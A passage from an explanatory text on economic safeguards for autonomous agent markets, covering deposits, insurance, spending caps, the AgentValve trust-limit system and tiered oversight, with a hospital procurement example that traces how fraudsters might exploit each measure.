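In the main numerical example, the agent earns 6 cents per period for each dollar of business and could steal 70 cents. Suppose it values income in the next period at 90% of the same income now. Its honest fees are then worth 0.06 / (1 − 0.9), or 60 cents per dollar of business. That is less than the 70 cents it could steal, so the temptation to cheat grows as its reputation improves. At 95%, the fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes the agent more honest. This simplified calculation assumes that reputation changes very slowly and leaves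 out what the agent would earn after restarting.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can reverse the result. With a deposit of 20 cents per dollar of business, the agent gains only 50 cents by stealing. If tying up the deposit costs it 3% per period, its honest income is worth 54 cents, so it again earns more by staying honest.

However, Gatta and colleagues found that a larger deposit never encourages an honest agent to put more effort into its work and may lead it to put in less, because the cost of the deposit makes extra business less profitable. Hu and Rong add that large deposits favour wealthy participants and don't deter attackers who are willing to lose the money.

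The model also assumes that a cheat always loses its deposit, but if detection is slow, the cheat may be able to withdraw the money first. If the fake supplier could withdraw its deposit on seven days' notice, the intruder could give notice on day 0 and have the money back three days before the auditor noticed anything. The deposit has to stay locked for longer than the whole delay, including the time the hospital needs to make a claim. The hospital also has to trust whoever decides whether the supplier cheated.

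Insurance could cover losses larger than the deposit, and Hu and Rong suggest pools that underwrite agents' performance. But one breached auditor could cause many claims at once. If 200 hospitals each lost $14,000, the insurer would owe $2.8 million. That risk would at least give another party a financial reason to check auditors. The insurer would probably ask how each auditor protects its keys and limit its cover for each one.

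### Caps on what a credential can authorise

The $3,000 cap per new supplier in the first table limits the loss even if nobody detects the fraud. But an intruder who controls the auditor's issuing system can invent ten suppliers and collect $3,000 from the hospital through each, for a total of $30,000, more than twice the original loss. The hospital therefore also needs a cap on its total exposure to new suppliers vouched for by the same auditor.

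Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to a whole market. In their system, AgentValve, participants limit how much they trust specific other participants. A payment can go through only if enough unused trust exists along one or more paths from the payer to the recipient. The system reserves that amount of trust until the payer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

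Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to members of an attacker's group. Honest agents can then have at most $20 at risk with the group at any one time, even if the attacker creates thousands of identities that vouch for each other. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, as the design guarantees. Approving a common payment cost between about $0.04 and $0.21, which is trivial for a glove order but too much for agents that sell services for a few cents.

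The system still starts from a set of participants that everyone must trust, much like a trust list. It also works best when harm appears quickly. A buyer that hasn't noticed a leak of its payment details might give good feedback, and the attacker could then reuse the same trust.

Caps can also vary with the type of action, and Hu and Rong propose four levels. To read public information, an agent needs only its own description and any available credentials. Small, reversible payments require signed requests and a small deposit. Actions with serious consequences require proof of what the agent is running or doing, and a deposit or insurance that matches the worst possible loss. Life-critical work also needs human oversight and limits nobody can override. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, sees such limits as the source of agents' economic value, because companies can delegate more once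 they know how much an agent can do.

Caps also limit honest suppliers. A new firm that can deliver $50,000 of gloves gets an order for $3,000. The hospital can raise the cap as deliveries arrive, but a patient fraudster might fill small orders for months and then disappear with the first large payment. The hospital should never raise the cap above what it can afford to lose, however good the supplier's record.
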